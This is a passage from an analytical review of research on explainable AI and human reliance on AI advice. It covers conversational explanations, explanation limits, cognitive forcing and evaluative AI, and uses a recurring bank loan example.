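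People may knowingly accept such losses. In the design study, most participants preferred rules that matched their own reasoning, although the guideline rules were more accurate. One said, "the more I focused on accuracy, like, the less I used logic." Her preference is reasonable if the data are unrepresentative and her logic is sound, but a rule that seems logical can still be wrong.

This can happen to experts too. In a study included in Kornowicz's dissertation, Kornowicz and several co-authors compared ways to build a scoring list for COVID-19 from the records of 696 patients. Medical experts had given contact with an infected person three points, the maximum for any feature. They were right that contact spreads the virus, but in these records, patients with such contact were slightly less likely to test positive, perhaps because people who knew of a contact got tested even without symptoms.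 After its first two features, the experts' list did worse than lists with features in random order, and worse than using no features at all.

Yet human knowledge helped when data were scarce. When the researchers kept only a fifth of the training data, the experts' list outperformed the data-driven one from the third feature onwards on one measure and from the seventh on another. An algorithm trained on few examples can learn coincidental patterns, and an expert's edit may remove such errors.

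The risk is also smaller when people can see for themselves what is right. In *Human Cognitive Biases in Explanation-Based Interaction* (Pesenti, Tentori and colleagues, 2025), 713 people reviewed boxes that an AI had supposedly drawn around faces in blurred photographs, and moved any that were misplaced. Their corrections were generally satisfactory, and it made little difference whether the AI's errors came early or late. Most people can recognise a face even in a blurred picture, whereas a loan officer can't check a repayment forecast by looking at it.

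A test for errors that users introduce when they edit a model would need two parts. In the first, which concerns the model, researchers would record what users believe, then measure the model's accuracy before and after each edit on cases from the setting where people will use it. These cases should be new to both the user and the model. The comparison would show which predictions each edit corrected and which it made wrong, and whether edits that bring the model closer to the user's beliefs correct more predictions than they make wrong.

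In the second part, participants would decide on both kinds of case before and after seeing the edited model's prediction. Some would have edited the model themselves, and others would use the same model without having edited it. If the editors accepted more of the spoiled predictions, editing would have made them worse at catching the model's errors.

Neither study ran the full test. Chen and colleagues measured the final models' accuracy on both halves of the data, which revealed the loss, but they did not report accuracy before and after each edit or ask participants for their own decisions. Heid and colleagues recorded beliefs in advance and tracked how each model moved between those beliefs and the data-driven model. But closeness to the data-driven model is a poor measure of truth here, because that model did worse than the expected result of always answering 65%. Heid and colleagues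 also state that the jointly built models outperformed the data-driven one, but the scores they report are for the advisers' estimates, not the models themselves.

A bank could do much of the first part before using an officer's new rule, by applying the rule to past loans and checking who repaid. But it would learn little about whether a more lenient rule is a mistake, because it has no repayment records for the applicants it refused.

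## Working out an explanation in conversation

A loan officer who edits a rule has to read it, find what is wrong with it and write something better. In a conversation, she could say what puzzles her and get an answer that addresses it. Researchers from the universities of Paderborn and Bielefeld, working together in the "Constructing Explainability" centre, have built a theory on this idea. They call it co-construction: the two sides build an explanation together over several turns, each adjusting to the other.

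Rohlfing (2020), in *Explanation as a social practice*, objects that researchers usually consider an explanation complete once it accurately describes how a system works internally, regardless of who receives it. Adapting the explanation to a user's preferences is not enough either, because people often discover what they need to know only while they are talking.

The explainer's role in co-construction is monitoring and scaffolding, terms from research on learning and development. Monitoring means working out what the listener has understood from her questions, answers and hesitations. Scaffolding means giving her the help she needs for the next step and withdrawing it once she can manage alone. The listener steers the explanation by asking questions, objecting and showing what she has or hasn't understood.

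### One recommendation, talked through

Suppose the AI again advises refusing the baker's loan, and the officer asks why. The system names irregular income and asks whether she has seen the monthly figures. She replies that she has, and that the two months without income were when the baker moved premises. The system had prepared an explanation of how it measures irregularity, but her answer shows that she understands the figures and doubts its interpretation of them. So it drops that explanation and shows her that it would still advise refusing the loan with those two months left out.

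She asks what else counts against him. The system replies that his debt is high for a business of that size and asks her to put this in her own words. She says he owes a lot of money, which leaves out the comparison with similar businesses, so the system adds what bakeries of that size usually owe. She then states the reason correctly, and the system stops offering help.

Kornowicz and eleven co-authors (2024) outlined the software that such an exchange would need, in a paper that is also a chapter of his dissertation. The software would update several models as the conversation goes on.

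| What the system keeps track of | In the baker's case |
|---|---|
| The subject of the explanation | Irregular income and high debt led to the advice to refuse |
| What it believes the officer understands now | She knows the monthly figures but not the comparison of debts |
| What it expects her to understand after its next explanation | Bakeries of this size usually owe much less |
| What it intends her to understand in the end | Why the advice is to refuse even without the two empty months |

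The next explanation should close the gap between the second and third rows. The paper treats this gap as a distance between two points and calls it the explanation gradient. At each turn, the system picks the step that should move the user furthest along this gradient, and it finishes when the second row matches the fourth. The gap can also grow during the conversation, for instance when the officer mentions a fact that the system had not considered.

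To keep these models current, the software would run a loop borrowed from IBM's design for self-managing computers. It would register the officer's remark, compare it with what it had predicted she would understand, plan the next step and carry it out. In 2024, the co-authors called their architecture a hypothesis because nobody had fully built it. Heid and colleagues also use the word "co-construction" for work with their scoring-list tool PSLvis, but that work involves no conversation.

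By this standard, a conversation succeeds when the user understands the explanation as intended. That is reasonable for a teacher who knows the subject, but an AI may be wrong about the baker. A successful conversation could then leave the officer understanding the reasons for a bad recommendation, and perhaps more inclined to follow it. Her objections might expose the mistake, but only if she knows enough to raise them.

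### Five versions of the same loan decisions

Researchers at Delft University of Technology tested whether a simpler kind of conversation helps people decide when to follow advice. *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju, 2025) reports results from 306 people in five groups. *Interactive Model Explanations for Greater Intelligibility* (Aishwarya, 2023), an earlier master's thesis, reports results from 245. The first four groups in the published paper also total 245, so the two almost certainly describe the same experiment, with a fifth group added later, and shouldn't count as independent findings.

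Each participant judged whether ten loan applicants were creditworthy, using eleven facts about each applicant, such as income, loan amount and credit history. They made one decision before seeing the AI's advice and another after. The AI judged seven of the ten applicants correctly. In a pilot study, people without AI had been correct about 60% of the time.

One group saw the advice without any explanation. The other four could look at the same five kinds of explanation:

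- how one fact, such as income, affects creditworthiness in general
- which facts counted most for this applicant
- the smallest change that would reverse the advice
- what the AI would advise if some facts were different
- the series of questions and answers that led to the advice

The groups reached these explanations in different ways. With the dashboard, people clicked on tabs. In the menu chat, they clicked buttons to choose prepared questions and had to view at least two kinds of explanation per applicant. The steered chat worked the same way, but also drew attention to the three facts the participant had named as most important for the first decision. In the free chat, people typed freely to GPT-4, a language model, which ran the explanation software and put the results into words.

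| | No explanation | Dashboard | Menu chat | Steered chat | Free chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average time | 22 min | 34 min | 52 min | 45 min | 62 min |
| Correct final decisions | 62% | 65% | 67% | 64% | 63% |
| Relative AI reliance | 35% | 50% | 60% | 52% | 48% |
| Relative self-reliance | 57% | 29% | 23% | 26% | 11% |
| Final decision matched right advice | 76% | 86% | 90% | 85% | 87% |
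| Final decision matched wrong advice | 70% | 85% | 87% | 85% | 93% |

He and colleagues don't give the last two rows, but they follow from the published accuracy and agreement rates. In the free chat group, for example, the average participant agreed with the AI on 8.9 of the ten applicants and was right about 6.3. If *x* is the number of times she agreed with right advice and *y* the number of times she agreed with wrong advice, then

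*x* + *y* = 8.9 and *x* + (3 − *y*) = 6.3

which gives *x* = 6.1 out of 7 and *y* = 2.8 out of 3. These figures include cases where her first answer already matched the advice.

Explanations made people agree more with the AI, and the increase was about as large for wrong advice as for right advice, or larger. Because most of the advice was right, accuracy still rose slightly, though the differences between groups were not significant (p = 0.059). No group reached 70% accuracy, which participants would have achieved by accepting every recommendation.

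All four groups with explanations were significantly worse than the group without them at keeping a right answer when given wrong advice. The free chat group was also significantly worse at this than the dashboard group. Only the menu chat group switched to right advice significantly more than the group without explanations. That result is doubtful because the overall test behind it (p = 0.026) missed the threshold of 0.0125 that the researchers had set to allow for four hypotheses. The dashboard and menu chat groups did not differ significantly in any kind of reliance, although the menu chat took 18 minutes longer.

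The reliance measures are rough. The AI made only three mistakes, so each person's self-reliance score depends on three cases at most. In the group without explanations, people switched in 31% of all disagreements, which is less than the average rate for either right advice (35%) or wrong advice (43%). Averaging each person's rates can produce this apparent contradiction when many of those rates come from one or two cases. The model was also highly confident in two of its three mistakes, and He and colleagues chose them partly for that reason, so ordinary mistakes might be easier to catch.

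Comparisons with the free chat also need care. He and colleagues recruited that group afterwards, outside their preregistered plan, so participants were not randomly assigned between the free chat and the other versions. The group also looked at different explanations. People in the menu chat opened the general plots 13.5 times each on average, while people in the free chat opened them 3.6 times and looked more often at the reasons for the individual recommendation. Those reasons may be more persuasive however the system delivers them.

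### Feeling informed and accepting wrong advice

In their hypothesis tests, He and colleagues found no significant difference between the dashboard and the two rule-based chats in ratings of understanding or any measure of trust, although their abstract states that conversation improved both compared with the dashboard. Participants with these three interfaces found the AI more understandable and predictable than people without explanations did, but their belief in its competence and their general trust were not significantly higher. In the thesis, Aishwarya reports no significant difference between dashboard and conversation in understanding, trust or reliance.

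The researchers also measured understanding more objectively, by comparing the three facts that participants said had influenced their decision with the facts that had counted most for the AI. The free chat group did significantly worse on this measure than the other three groups with explanations. However, the measure partly reflects agreement with the AI. An officer who understood that the AI relied on income, but decided on other grounds because she thought it was wrong, would get a low score.

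Participants who said more strongly that the explanations had helped them understand the influential facts agreed with the AI more often (r = 0.25) but were no more accurate (r = 0.05). When the AI was wrong, they kept their own correct answers less often (r = −0.29). Participants who found the explanations more useful were somewhat better at accepting correct advice (r = 0.23) but worse at rejecting wrong advice (r = −0.30).

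He and colleagues suspect an illusion of explanatory depth, people's tendency to overestimate their own understanding. On this account, exploring the explanations makes users feel that they have checked the advice, and fluent conversation strengthens that feeling. This is plausible, but it doesn't fit all the results. If the illusion were strongest in the free chat, that group should have trusted the AI most. Its trust ratings were slightly, but not significantly, lower than those of the other groups with explanations, yet it accepted the most wrong advice.

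Some of the correlation may also come from personality. Participants who were generally inclined to trust automated systems reported more understanding (r = 0.34) and resisted wrong advice less (r = −0.19). Such people could give high ratings and accept most recommendations whatever the explanations contained. Researchers could better test the illusion by asking participants to explain the AI's advice in detail, then checking whether their ratings of their own understanding dropped and they became more careful.

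Messages in the free chat suggest another possible cause. The 61 participants sent 1,946 messages, about 40% of which followed the suggested questions. Some participants asked the chatbot for its own opinion, such as whether it thought the applicant was creditworthy. If the chatbot's reply agreed with the recommendation, it may have sounded like a second opinion, although it was based on explanations of the same model. He and colleagues don't report how often this happened or whether it changed anyone's decision.

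*Explanations as Dialogues* (Mathur and Desai, 2026), a position paper without an experiment, describes a related problem. A traveller tells a chatbot that he has a child with him and likes the outdoors, and it later recommends a destination with family-friendly parks. When he asks why, it mentions the child. This sounds convincing because it refers to something he said, but he can't tell whether the child affected the recommendation or the chatbot added the reason afterwards. In the Delft study, explanation software supplied the underlying results. This reduces the risk, but a language model can still make a weak reason sound strong.

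Lomo and Singh (2025), in *Interactive XAI and Appropriate Reliance*, announced an experiment on the same question at ICIS, an information systems conference. The experiment compares explanations given as fixed charts or as dialogue, in a task where people try to detect deception. They expect dialogue to help people accept right advice and reject wrong advice, which would contradict the Delft results, but their abstract reports no findings.

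### Do language models adapt to the listener?

None of the Delft chats was designed to meet the requirements for an explainer in the Paderborn and Bielefeld theory. The menu chat followed a script, and nobody told GPT-4 to check what users had understood. Fichtel, Spliethöver and colleagues (2025) tested whether a language model would check this if instructed to, in *Investigating Co-Constructive Behavior of Large Language Models in Explanation Dialogues*.

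The study used two versions of Llama 3.1, an open model from 2024. The basic version had instructions to explain a topic to the user. The other also had definitions of monitoring and scaffolding, and instructions to apply both without mentioning them. Participants talked to one version for up to 15 minutes about the board game Quarto, black holes or the stages of sleep, and then took a test. The analysis covers 277 people. The topics involved no advice to follow or reject, so the study tests only whether the model explained well.

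The extra instructions led the model to test people's prior knowledge more often and ask more questions to check that they had understood. (Other systems ask questions for a different purpose, to make users reason for themselves.) In response, participants contributed more information and gave more explanations of their own. They also sent more messages (9.3 on average, compared with 8.2) and rated the model as more co-constructive (4.1 out of 5, compared with 3.7).

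However, they didn't learn measurably more.

| | Basic instructions | Co-constructive instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Felt understanding before (1 to 5) | 2.4 | 2.5 |
| Felt understanding after (1 to 5) | 3.7 | 3.8 |
| Correct answers about the topic | 75.1% | 74.6% |
| Correct answers on applying it | 67.0% | 69.5% |

Fichtel and colleagues report that with the co-constructive instructions, fewer people scored in the middle on the first test and more scored either high or low. They suggest that the approach helped some participants in a way the averages don't show. But the same pattern would appear if the approach helped some people and confused others. The difference in spread is also small, with a standard deviation of 16.6 percentage points compared with 15.6.

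The model was better at asking questions than at adjusting its explanations. The researchers compared its explanations before and after a participant signalled that something was unclear, in 14 conversations. A standard index of reading difficulty fell by 15.0% for sleep and 13.8% for black holes, but rose by 37.8% for Quarto, so participants who were already confused received a harder text. With so few conversations and such large variation, none of these figures is reliable on its own, but together they give no sign of consistent adjustment. The index also misses other ways to adapt, such as adding a good example, which could help more than shortening a sentence.

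Both versions tended to give long, one-sided explanations. Even with the co-constructive instructions, replies averaged 12 sentences of about 18 words each, or more than 200 words. In nine conversations that the researchers read closely, users often had to make an effort before the model took their understanding into account. Fichtel and colleagues describe a similar result from Klowait and colleagues (2024), who had a model based on GPT-4 explain AI and found co-constructive behaviour only when participants drew it out.

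Participants who explained more themselves did slightly better on the test (τ = 0.16, where 1 is a perfect match in ranking). This agrees with older research in which people learned by explaining things to themselves, though people who already understood the topic would also have found it easier to explain. Participants who were more motivated at the start also rated the model as more co-constructive (τ = 0.18). A busy loan officer may be less motivated than volunteers who could earn a bonus for showing interest.

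Newer models may monitor and adjust better than Llama 3.1 did. If they do, users would probably understand the reasons for a recommendation better, but the Delft results suggest that this may not help them notice when the recommendation is wrong.

### Correcting what users read into an explanation

People can also misread an explanation they think they understand. Suppose a chart shows how much each fact counted for or against the baker, and "four years in business" counted against him. The officer concludes that the baker would score higher if he waited two years. That may be true, but the chart only shows how much his four years in business contributed to his current score, not how the score would change if that number were different.

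*Explanation Navigator* (Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi, 2026) studied this kind of mistake by interviewing nine people without training in machine learning. The interviewees saw explanations of an AI's score for a credit card customer and answered questions, some of which the explanation could not settle. They mostly read the explanations correctly, but when an explanation didn't contain the answer, they tended to make assumptions about how it worked and answer anyway. Four of the nine made the officer's mistake with the contributions chart. All nine used the shape of curves that show how the score would change if one fact changed to infer which fact had mattered most to the current score.

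Seeing more explanations did not reliably correct these mistakes. When the interviewees saw all the explanations together on a dashboard, several kept using their favourite one for every question and treated the others as confirmation. They then used a chatbot that answered each question with a suitable explanation, much as the Delft chats did. One participant read its correct explanation of which facts had mattered most but still insisted on working this out from the curves. The chatbot had not mentioned that the participant's earlier inference was wrong.

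Explanation Navigator adds that missing step. For each kind of explanation, it stores the purpose, how the software produces it and what users can't infer from it. When the officer asks whether two more years in business would help, a language model compares her question with this record. The system explains why the contributions chart doesn't contain the answer, then shows her the curve for years in business, which does. The explanation software calculates the curve, so the language model can't invent the numbers.

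In an online study with 316 people, half saw contributions charts and half saw curves. Within each half, some received only a short note about what the explanation shows. Others could ask a chatbot that pointed out which questions the explanation couldn't answer, and others had the full Navigator, which also supplied an explanation that could answer them. Those with a chatbot had to ask at least five questions about each of two practice cases. All participants then answered ten questions about new cases, without a chatbot. The correct answer to six of these was "cannot tell from this explanation".

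| Correct answers | Short note | Chatbot that points out limits | Full Navigator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contributions chart, answerable questions | 67.6% | 79.2% | 80.4% |
| Contributions chart, unanswerable questions | 28.7% | 49.7% | 65.7% |
| Curves, unanswerable questions | 16.4% | 34.3% | 60.6% |

All the improvements on unanswerable questions are significant, including those from the limited chatbot to the full Navigator. The published overall accuracies for the contributions chart, 49.3% with the note and 76.0% with the Navigator, are four to five points higher than these separate figures imply, but this doesn't affect the pattern. About 77.5% of the questions people asked the chatbots went beyond what the explanation in front of them could answer, which is the situation the chatbots were built for.

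Practice with the chatbot seems to have taught people what each explanation can show, rather than just to choose "cannot tell" whenever they were unsure. If they had learned only to do that, they should have done worse on the answerable questions. With the full Navigator they did better on these too, by 12.8 percentage points for the contributions chart and 13.4 for the curves.

The study can't show that people need a conversation for this, because no group received a written list of what an explanation doesn't show. The note described only what it does show. Such a list might have worked as well and taken less time. Xuan and colleagues left the ordinary chatbot out of the online study because it had failed in the interviews, so the evidence that a chatbot needs to correct users as well as answer their questions comes from nine people.

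Users did not always like learning about an explanation's limits. Those who saw the contributions chart with the limited chatbot gave it lower ratings for sufficient detail than people who had only the note, although they understood it better. The rating recovered with the full Navigator. In the Delft study, people who felt well informed were worse at resisting wrong advice, so a design that lowers satisfaction by showing an explanation's limits might be useful.

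Xuan and colleagues did not test this, because they measured neither trust nor reliance. Their participants interpreted explanations but never had to decide whether a customer should get more credit. An officer who knows what a chart can't show has one less reason to be overconfident, but she still needs to know something about bakeries to recognise that the AI is wrong about this one. Researchers could test how much knowing a chart's limits helps by giving the Navigator to people who make loan decisions both before and after seeing the AI's advice, as the Delft participants did.

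## Weighing the evidence and drawing the conclusion oneself

Explanation Navigator corrected what people read into an explanation, but only after the AI had reached its conclusion. Other designs give the user a larger part in reaching the conclusion. They withhold the AI's advice until she has had time to think, or give her information to reason from without any advice. In the baker's case, the software might list evidence that the baker will or won't repay and let the loan officer decide. She then can't simply accept the software's conclusion, although she can still reason badly from the evidence.

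### Holding the advice back

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, argued that people decide whether to follow an AI based on a general impression of how good it is, and seldom examine each explanation they see. To counter this, the researchers used cognitive forcing, which in medicine means interrupting a doctor's quick judgement with something like a checklist or a pause.

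In their experiment, 199 people saw photographs of meals. They had to find the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and replace it with a low-carbohydrate one of similar flavour, choosing both from lists of about ten options. A simulated AI found the right ingredient in 75% of the meals. In the rest, it overlooked that ingredient. With a plate of chicken, rice and broccoli, for example, it might miss the rice and suggest replacing the broccoli, an error that people could catch by looking at the photograph.

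The researchers tested three forcing designs:

- *On demand.* The AI's suggestion and explanation appeared only if the participant clicked a button.
- *Deciding first.* The participant chose without help, then saw the suggestion and explanation and could change her answer.
- *Waiting.* A message said that the AI was processing the image, and the suggestion and explanation appeared after 30 seconds.

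Two ordinary designs showed the suggestion and explanation at once, and one of them also showed the AI's confidence when the AI was unsure. Another version had no AI. The main analysis pooled the three forcing designs and the two ordinary ones.

| | No AI | Advice at once | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found the right ingredient, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Found the right ingredient, AI wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
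| Chose the AI's wrong ingredient | – | 64% | 48% |
| Ingredient and replacement both right, all meals | 17% | 35% | 33% |
| Ingredient and replacement both right, AI wrong | 18% | 3% | 9% |
| Would like to use the system frequently (1 to 5) | 3.13 | 3.78 | 3.62 |
| Trusted the AI's suggestions (1 to 5) | – | 3.91 | 3.72 |
| Found the system complex (1 to 5) | 3.19 | 2.64 | 2.95 |

Forcing designs reduced overreliance on the AI's choice of ingredient from 64% to 48% (p = 0.003). Overreliance on the AI for the whole decision, including the replacement, fell from 30% to 26%, but this change was not significant. When the AI was wrong about a meal, people with a forcing design were still far less likely to find the right ingredient than people without AI.

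Forcing did not make people more accurate overall, which is surprising at first. The AI was wrong about a quarter of the meals, and forcing raised accuracy on those by 19 points, so overall accuracy should have risen by almost 5 points. It rose by 1. The published averages imply roughly this:

Advice at once: 0.75 × 72% + 0.25 × 8% = 56%

Cognitive forcing: 0.75 × 67% + 0.25 × 27% = 57%

On this estimate, people found the right ingredient less often when the AI was right (67% of the time instead of 72%), which cancelled most of the gain. The estimate is rough because the averages come from separate statistical models, but it suggests that forcing made people more reluctant to follow the AI in general as well as better at catching its mistakes.

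Buçinca and colleagues also report a trade-off: people gave the poorest ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most. The group averages only partly support this. Participants found the forcing designs significantly more complex, but the differences in trust and in willingness to use the system were not significant. The three forcing designs also did not differ significantly from one another in ratings or performance. The evidence for the trade-off is mainly correlational. When the AI was wrong, participants performed better with systems that they trusted less, liked less and found harder to use.

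Those correlations could arise because people who catch an AI's mistakes have good reason to think less of it, as with the sparrow model. A more pleasant design that exposed as many mistakes might therefore get low ratings too.

Forcing helped most among people who enjoy demanding mental work, a trait psychologists call need for cognition, but most of the drop in ratings also came from them. In this half of the sample, forcing cut overreliance on the AI's choice of ingredient from 77% to 57%, and willingness to use the system fell from 3.75 to 3.44. In the other half, overreliance fell from 50% to 37%, which was not significant, and the ratings hardly changed.

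### Deciding first in a different task

In *Not All Trust is the Same*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2026) tested one of these designs on its own. They reused the dropout task from their earlier study of skipped explanations, in which the AI was wrong about four of the 15 students. Of the 298 participants, 152 saw the AI's suggestion straight away, and 146 had to make their own decision first. About half of each group also saw the three facts that best supported the suggestion.

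Participants who decided first overrelied on the AI more, accepting wrong suggestions significantly more often (coefficient 0.46, p = 0.001) whether or not they saw explanations. If the coefficient is in log-odds, as is usual, their odds of accepting a wrong suggestion were about 1.6 times as high. They also agreed with the AI slightly more often overall, but the difference was not quite significant (p = 0.06).

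The two experiments differ in several ways that could explain the opposite results.

| | Meals (2021) | Students (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Possible answers | About ten ingredients, then about ten replacements | Two |
| The AI's mistakes | Missed an ingredient visible in the photograph | Made a wrong forecast about a student |
| Share of cases the AI got wrong | 25% | 27% |
| What the researchers tested | Three forcing designs, pooled | Deciding first only |
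| What they compared it with | Advice with an explanation | Advice with or without an explanation |
| Effect on accepting wrong advice | Down from 64% to 48% for the ingredient | Up |

In the meal study, pooling the three designs may have hidden a weak result for the one in which users decided first. The designs did not differ significantly, but each had too few users to show that they worked equally well.

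The number of possible answers affects how much overreliance a study measures. A person who misjudges a meal alone has about nine wrong ingredients to choose from and will often pick a different one from the AI. With only two possible answers, anyone who misjudges one of the four students the AI gets wrong has already chosen the AI's answer. The AI then confirms the error, and the case counts as overreliance even though the advice didn't change the person's answer. If thinking alone led more people to the wrong answer about those four students, deciding first would seem to increase overreliance.

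Spillner and colleagues instead propose that people who had already taken time over a choice were more open to the AI's suggestion afterwards. This is hard to reconcile with their earlier finding that people gave up a first choice less often the longer they had spent on it. The first answers of the 146 people who decided first could help settle the matter by showing how many held the wrong view from the start and how many switched to it.

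A forecast is also harder to check than a photograph. A pause gives people time to notice the rice in a photograph, but extra time does little to help them judge whether a student with average grades and unpaid fees will graduate. Forcing may therefore help most when users can see the error once they look for it.

In this experiment too, deciding first did not always lower ratings. Among people who saw explanations, those who decided first reported more trust than those who did not (3.34 against 3.09 out of 5), but among people who saw none, they reported slightly less (3.20 against 3.25). The effect of deciding first differed significantly between the two groups. Spillner and colleagues conclude that the two-step procedure is valuable for studying how people use advice, but that showing the advice immediately might suit real applications better.

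### Asking a question, or explaining without recommending

People who decide first still see the AI's recommendation afterward. In *Don't Just Tell Me, Ask Me*, Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2023) instead had an AI turn its explanation into a question. Given the claim "Crime rose after the park opened, so the park caused it," an AI giving an ordinary explanation would say that the claim is flawed because one event can follow another without being caused by it. With the question version, the reader would have to answer something like "If crime rose after the park opened, does it follow that the park was the cause?"

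Danry and colleagues report that people were better at judging whether an argument was sound when the AI asked them questions than when it gave explanations. But a question directs the reader to one step in the argument, and many people will take it as a sign that the step is wrong. That helps if the AI has picked the right step. If the step is sound, a reader may convince herself that it is flawed, and she may hold on to that conclusion more firmly because it feels like her own than if the AI had given it to her. Better judgement while the questions are on screen also doesn't show that people would ask them unprompted later.

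Gajos and Mamykina (2022), in *Do People Engage Cognitively with AI?*, measured what people learned. Participants saw pairs of meals and chose the one with more fat, protein, carbohydrate or fibre. Each question depended on one fact, such as that avocados are a significant source of fat, and each fact came up three times with different meals. The first question tested whether the participant already knew the fact. The second came with help from a simulated AI, the Meal Assistant, or without it for comparison. The third tested whether the participant had learned the fact. Questions about eight facts were mixed together, so the three about any one fact did not appear in a row.

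| Experiment | People | What the AI provided | Better decisions with the AI | Learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 251 | Recommendation and explanation before the choice | Yes | No |
| 2 | 268 | Recommendation and explanation after a first choice | Yes | No |
| 3 | 221 | Explanation only | Yes | Yes |
| Repeat of 3 | 300 | Explanation only | Yes | Yes |

In the first experiment, participants learned no more from seeing the AI's recommendation together with a useful fact than from getting no help and being told only whether they had been right. This was true even when they made their own decision before seeing the AI's. They learned more only when the AI gave them a fact, such as that avocados are high in fat, and left them to work out which meal it favoured. Gajos and Mamykina attribute the difference to deeper engagement, since people have to use the explanation when they can't simply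 follow a recommendation.

Users saw two meals and a sentence about avocados, so they mainly had to find the avocado. Designers can be encouraged that this small step was enough for learning, since it takes little effort. But because the step was so small, the experiments are a poor guide to cases like the baker's, where an officer would have to weigh several reasons that point in different directions.

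The designs are less directly comparable than they appear in the table. Each experiment compared one form of AI help with the same two baselines, and no experiment randomly assigned people to see or not see the recommendation. The repeat with 300 people makes it less likely that the learning in the third experiment was a fluke, but differences between the groups of participants may still explain part of the contrast with the first two experiments.

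These experiments tested how well people learned and did not test whether they would reject bad advice. Participants were told that the Meal Assistant was not always right, but in the first experiment all its recommendations were correct. Withholding the recommendation would not protect people from a false explanation. Someone who read that avocados contain little fat would probably choose the wrong meal, and might also remember the error better if explanations are easier to remember without recommendations.

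### Evidence for and against, on request

Gajos and Mamykina's explanations pointed towards one answer. Evaluative AI, a framework Miller proposed in 2023, is meant to support more open reasoning. The system narrows a decision down to the most plausible options and gives evidence for and against each, but recommends none. The user decides which options to examine and when. Miller intended the framework for infrequent decisions with serious consequences.

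Kornowicz (2024), in *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework*, tested the part about evidence with 375 people in Germany. Participants read 20 facts about each of four real people, such as their age, education and working hours. They then used a slider that started at 50% to estimate the probability that the person earned more than the median income. They received a fixed £3 plus up to £6 for accuracy. This bonus was large for four estimates and was meant to make the decisions feel important.

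The AI was a simple statistical model that would have been correct for 15 of the 20 people the cases came from. A method called SHAP calculated how much each fact contributed to each prediction. For a graduate who worked part-time, the degree might count towards a high income and the part-time job against it. Participants saw these contributions as both bars and text, because people in a pretest had struggled to understand bars alone.

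Kornowicz randomly assigned participants to one of five conditions:

- no AI
- a recommendation only, in the form of the AI's estimated probability
- all the evidence for and against, without a recommendation
- the recommendation and all the evidence
- evaluative AI, with one button that revealed the evidence for and another that revealed the evidence against

He expected decisions made with evaluative AI to be the best, the slowest and the most demanding, but they were none of these. The table shows accuracy as a Brier score, where lower is better and always answering 50% scores 0.25.

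| | People | Brier score | Seconds per case | Mental workload (0 to 1) | Facts mentioned afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 62 | 0.200 | 41.3 | 0.264 | 3.08 |
| Recommendation only | 77 | 0.173 | 41.2 | 0.275 | 2.01 |
| Evidence only | 64 | 0.185 | 56.4 | 0.292 | 1.69 |
| Recommendation and evidence | 81 | 0.201 | 57.2 | 0.270 | 1.89 |
| Evaluative AI | 91 | 0.230 | 51.7 | 0.280 | 1.59 |

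The differences in accuracy were not significant (p = 0.154 after correction for multiple tests), but evaluative AI had the worst average, close to the score people would have got by leaving the slider alone. By a rough calculation from the published figures, its gap to the recommendation-only group is about three times the standard error. However, that calculation uses the largest of ten possible differences, chosen after the results were known. Scores also varied more in the evaluative group than in any other, so a few very poor ones may have worsened its average. The experiment therefore doesn't establish that evaluative AI made decisions worse, but it also gives no reason to think it made them better.

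Participants who received evidence took about 10 to 16 seconds longer per case than those with no AI or only a recommendation. Evaluative AI was somewhat quicker than the two designs that showed all the evidence from the start. Participants' ratings of mental workload on a standard questionnaire did not differ significantly. With only four cases, the extra time may have been too short to notice.

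Participants made limited use of their freedom to choose which evidence to see. Of the 91 people with evaluative AI, 57 (63%) opened both sets of evidence in every round. Most people who opened both did so within a few seconds, so they were probably just revealing everything. Someone testing a hunch would have been more likely to open one side, think about it and then check the other.

Kornowicz also asked participants to describe how they had decided. Those without AI mentioned about three facts on average, and those with any kind of AI mentioned two or fewer. He suggests that people handed some of their thinking over to the AI, even when it made no recommendation. The effect may be smaller than it appears, because about half of the participants who saw evidence mentioned the AI, and a person who writes "I looked at the AI's arguments" has less need to also list facts such as age and education.

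A question with only two answers is a hard test for this framework. Evidence for a high income is also evidence against a low one, so the user has no separate hypotheses to explore. The contributions also add up to the AI's prediction, so someone who compared the total length of the bars on each side by eye could roughly reconstruct the recommendation. The recommendation-only group received the result of the same sum, calculated correctly, and had the best average score.

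A study by Le and colleagues (2024), as Kornowicz describes it, had a more favourable result. Participants used six facts to classify house prices as low, medium or high. Those who received evidence for each option decided better than those who received recommendations, and took no longer. Three options give people more to explore than two, and six facts are easier to weigh than twenty. Participants also saw some of the evidence from the start, without having to ask for it. But unlike Kornowicz's study, this one had no group without AI and no group that saw both the recommendation and the evidence.

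Evaluative AI gives no advice for users to accept or reject, so the usual measures of reliance do not apply. The evidence it presents can still mislead them. To detect this, researchers would separate cases where the evidence on balance favours the right answer from cases where it favours the wrong one, then measure how closely people's estimates follow the evidence in each group. An average Brier score mixes the two groups. A loan officer who reads four plausible arguments for lending to the baker may be just as misled as one who reads "approve", and may be less likely to blame the software.

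### Skill that remains when the AI is gone

Independence from the advice describes how a person makes decisions with the AI, while skill is how well they would decide without it. A loan officer who dismisses every recommendation is completely independent, but without the software she might judge loans no better than on her first day. A colleague who follows every recommendation might learn from the explanations how seasonal businesses work and later manage well alone. Researchers measure skill by comparing people's unaided decisions on new cases before and after a period of working with the AI.

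Loss of skill is a practical concern. *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (Buçinca, Swaroop et al., 2025) cites an earlier study that found accountants' skills had deteriorated after years of using a system for managing fixed assets. The loss became apparent only when their firm discontinued the system. In their own experiment, Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues tested whether a better explanation could build skill even if the AI also gave the answer.

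Buçinca and colleagues started from the observation that a person who asks why something is so usually has an alternative in mind. A doctor who expected medication B wants to know why the system prefers A to B, and a list of A's merits may not tell her. A contrastive explanation compares the two. But the system doesn't know which alternative the user has in mind. It could ask her to decide first, but the researchers had reason to expect that people would dislike this, so they had the software predict her answer.

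The task was to choose the best of seven forms of exercise for a fictional person. Natalie, for example, is 62, retired and not very active. She wants to build muscle and become more flexible, and she likes indoor group activities. The software produces its explanation in four steps.

1. A model based on an expert's judgements scores the exercises, and the AI suggests the best one, pilates.
2. A second model, trained on the choices of laypeople, predicts what most people would pick instead, which is resistance training.
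3. The software compares the two exercises on intensity, goals and preferences. For each criterion, it calculates

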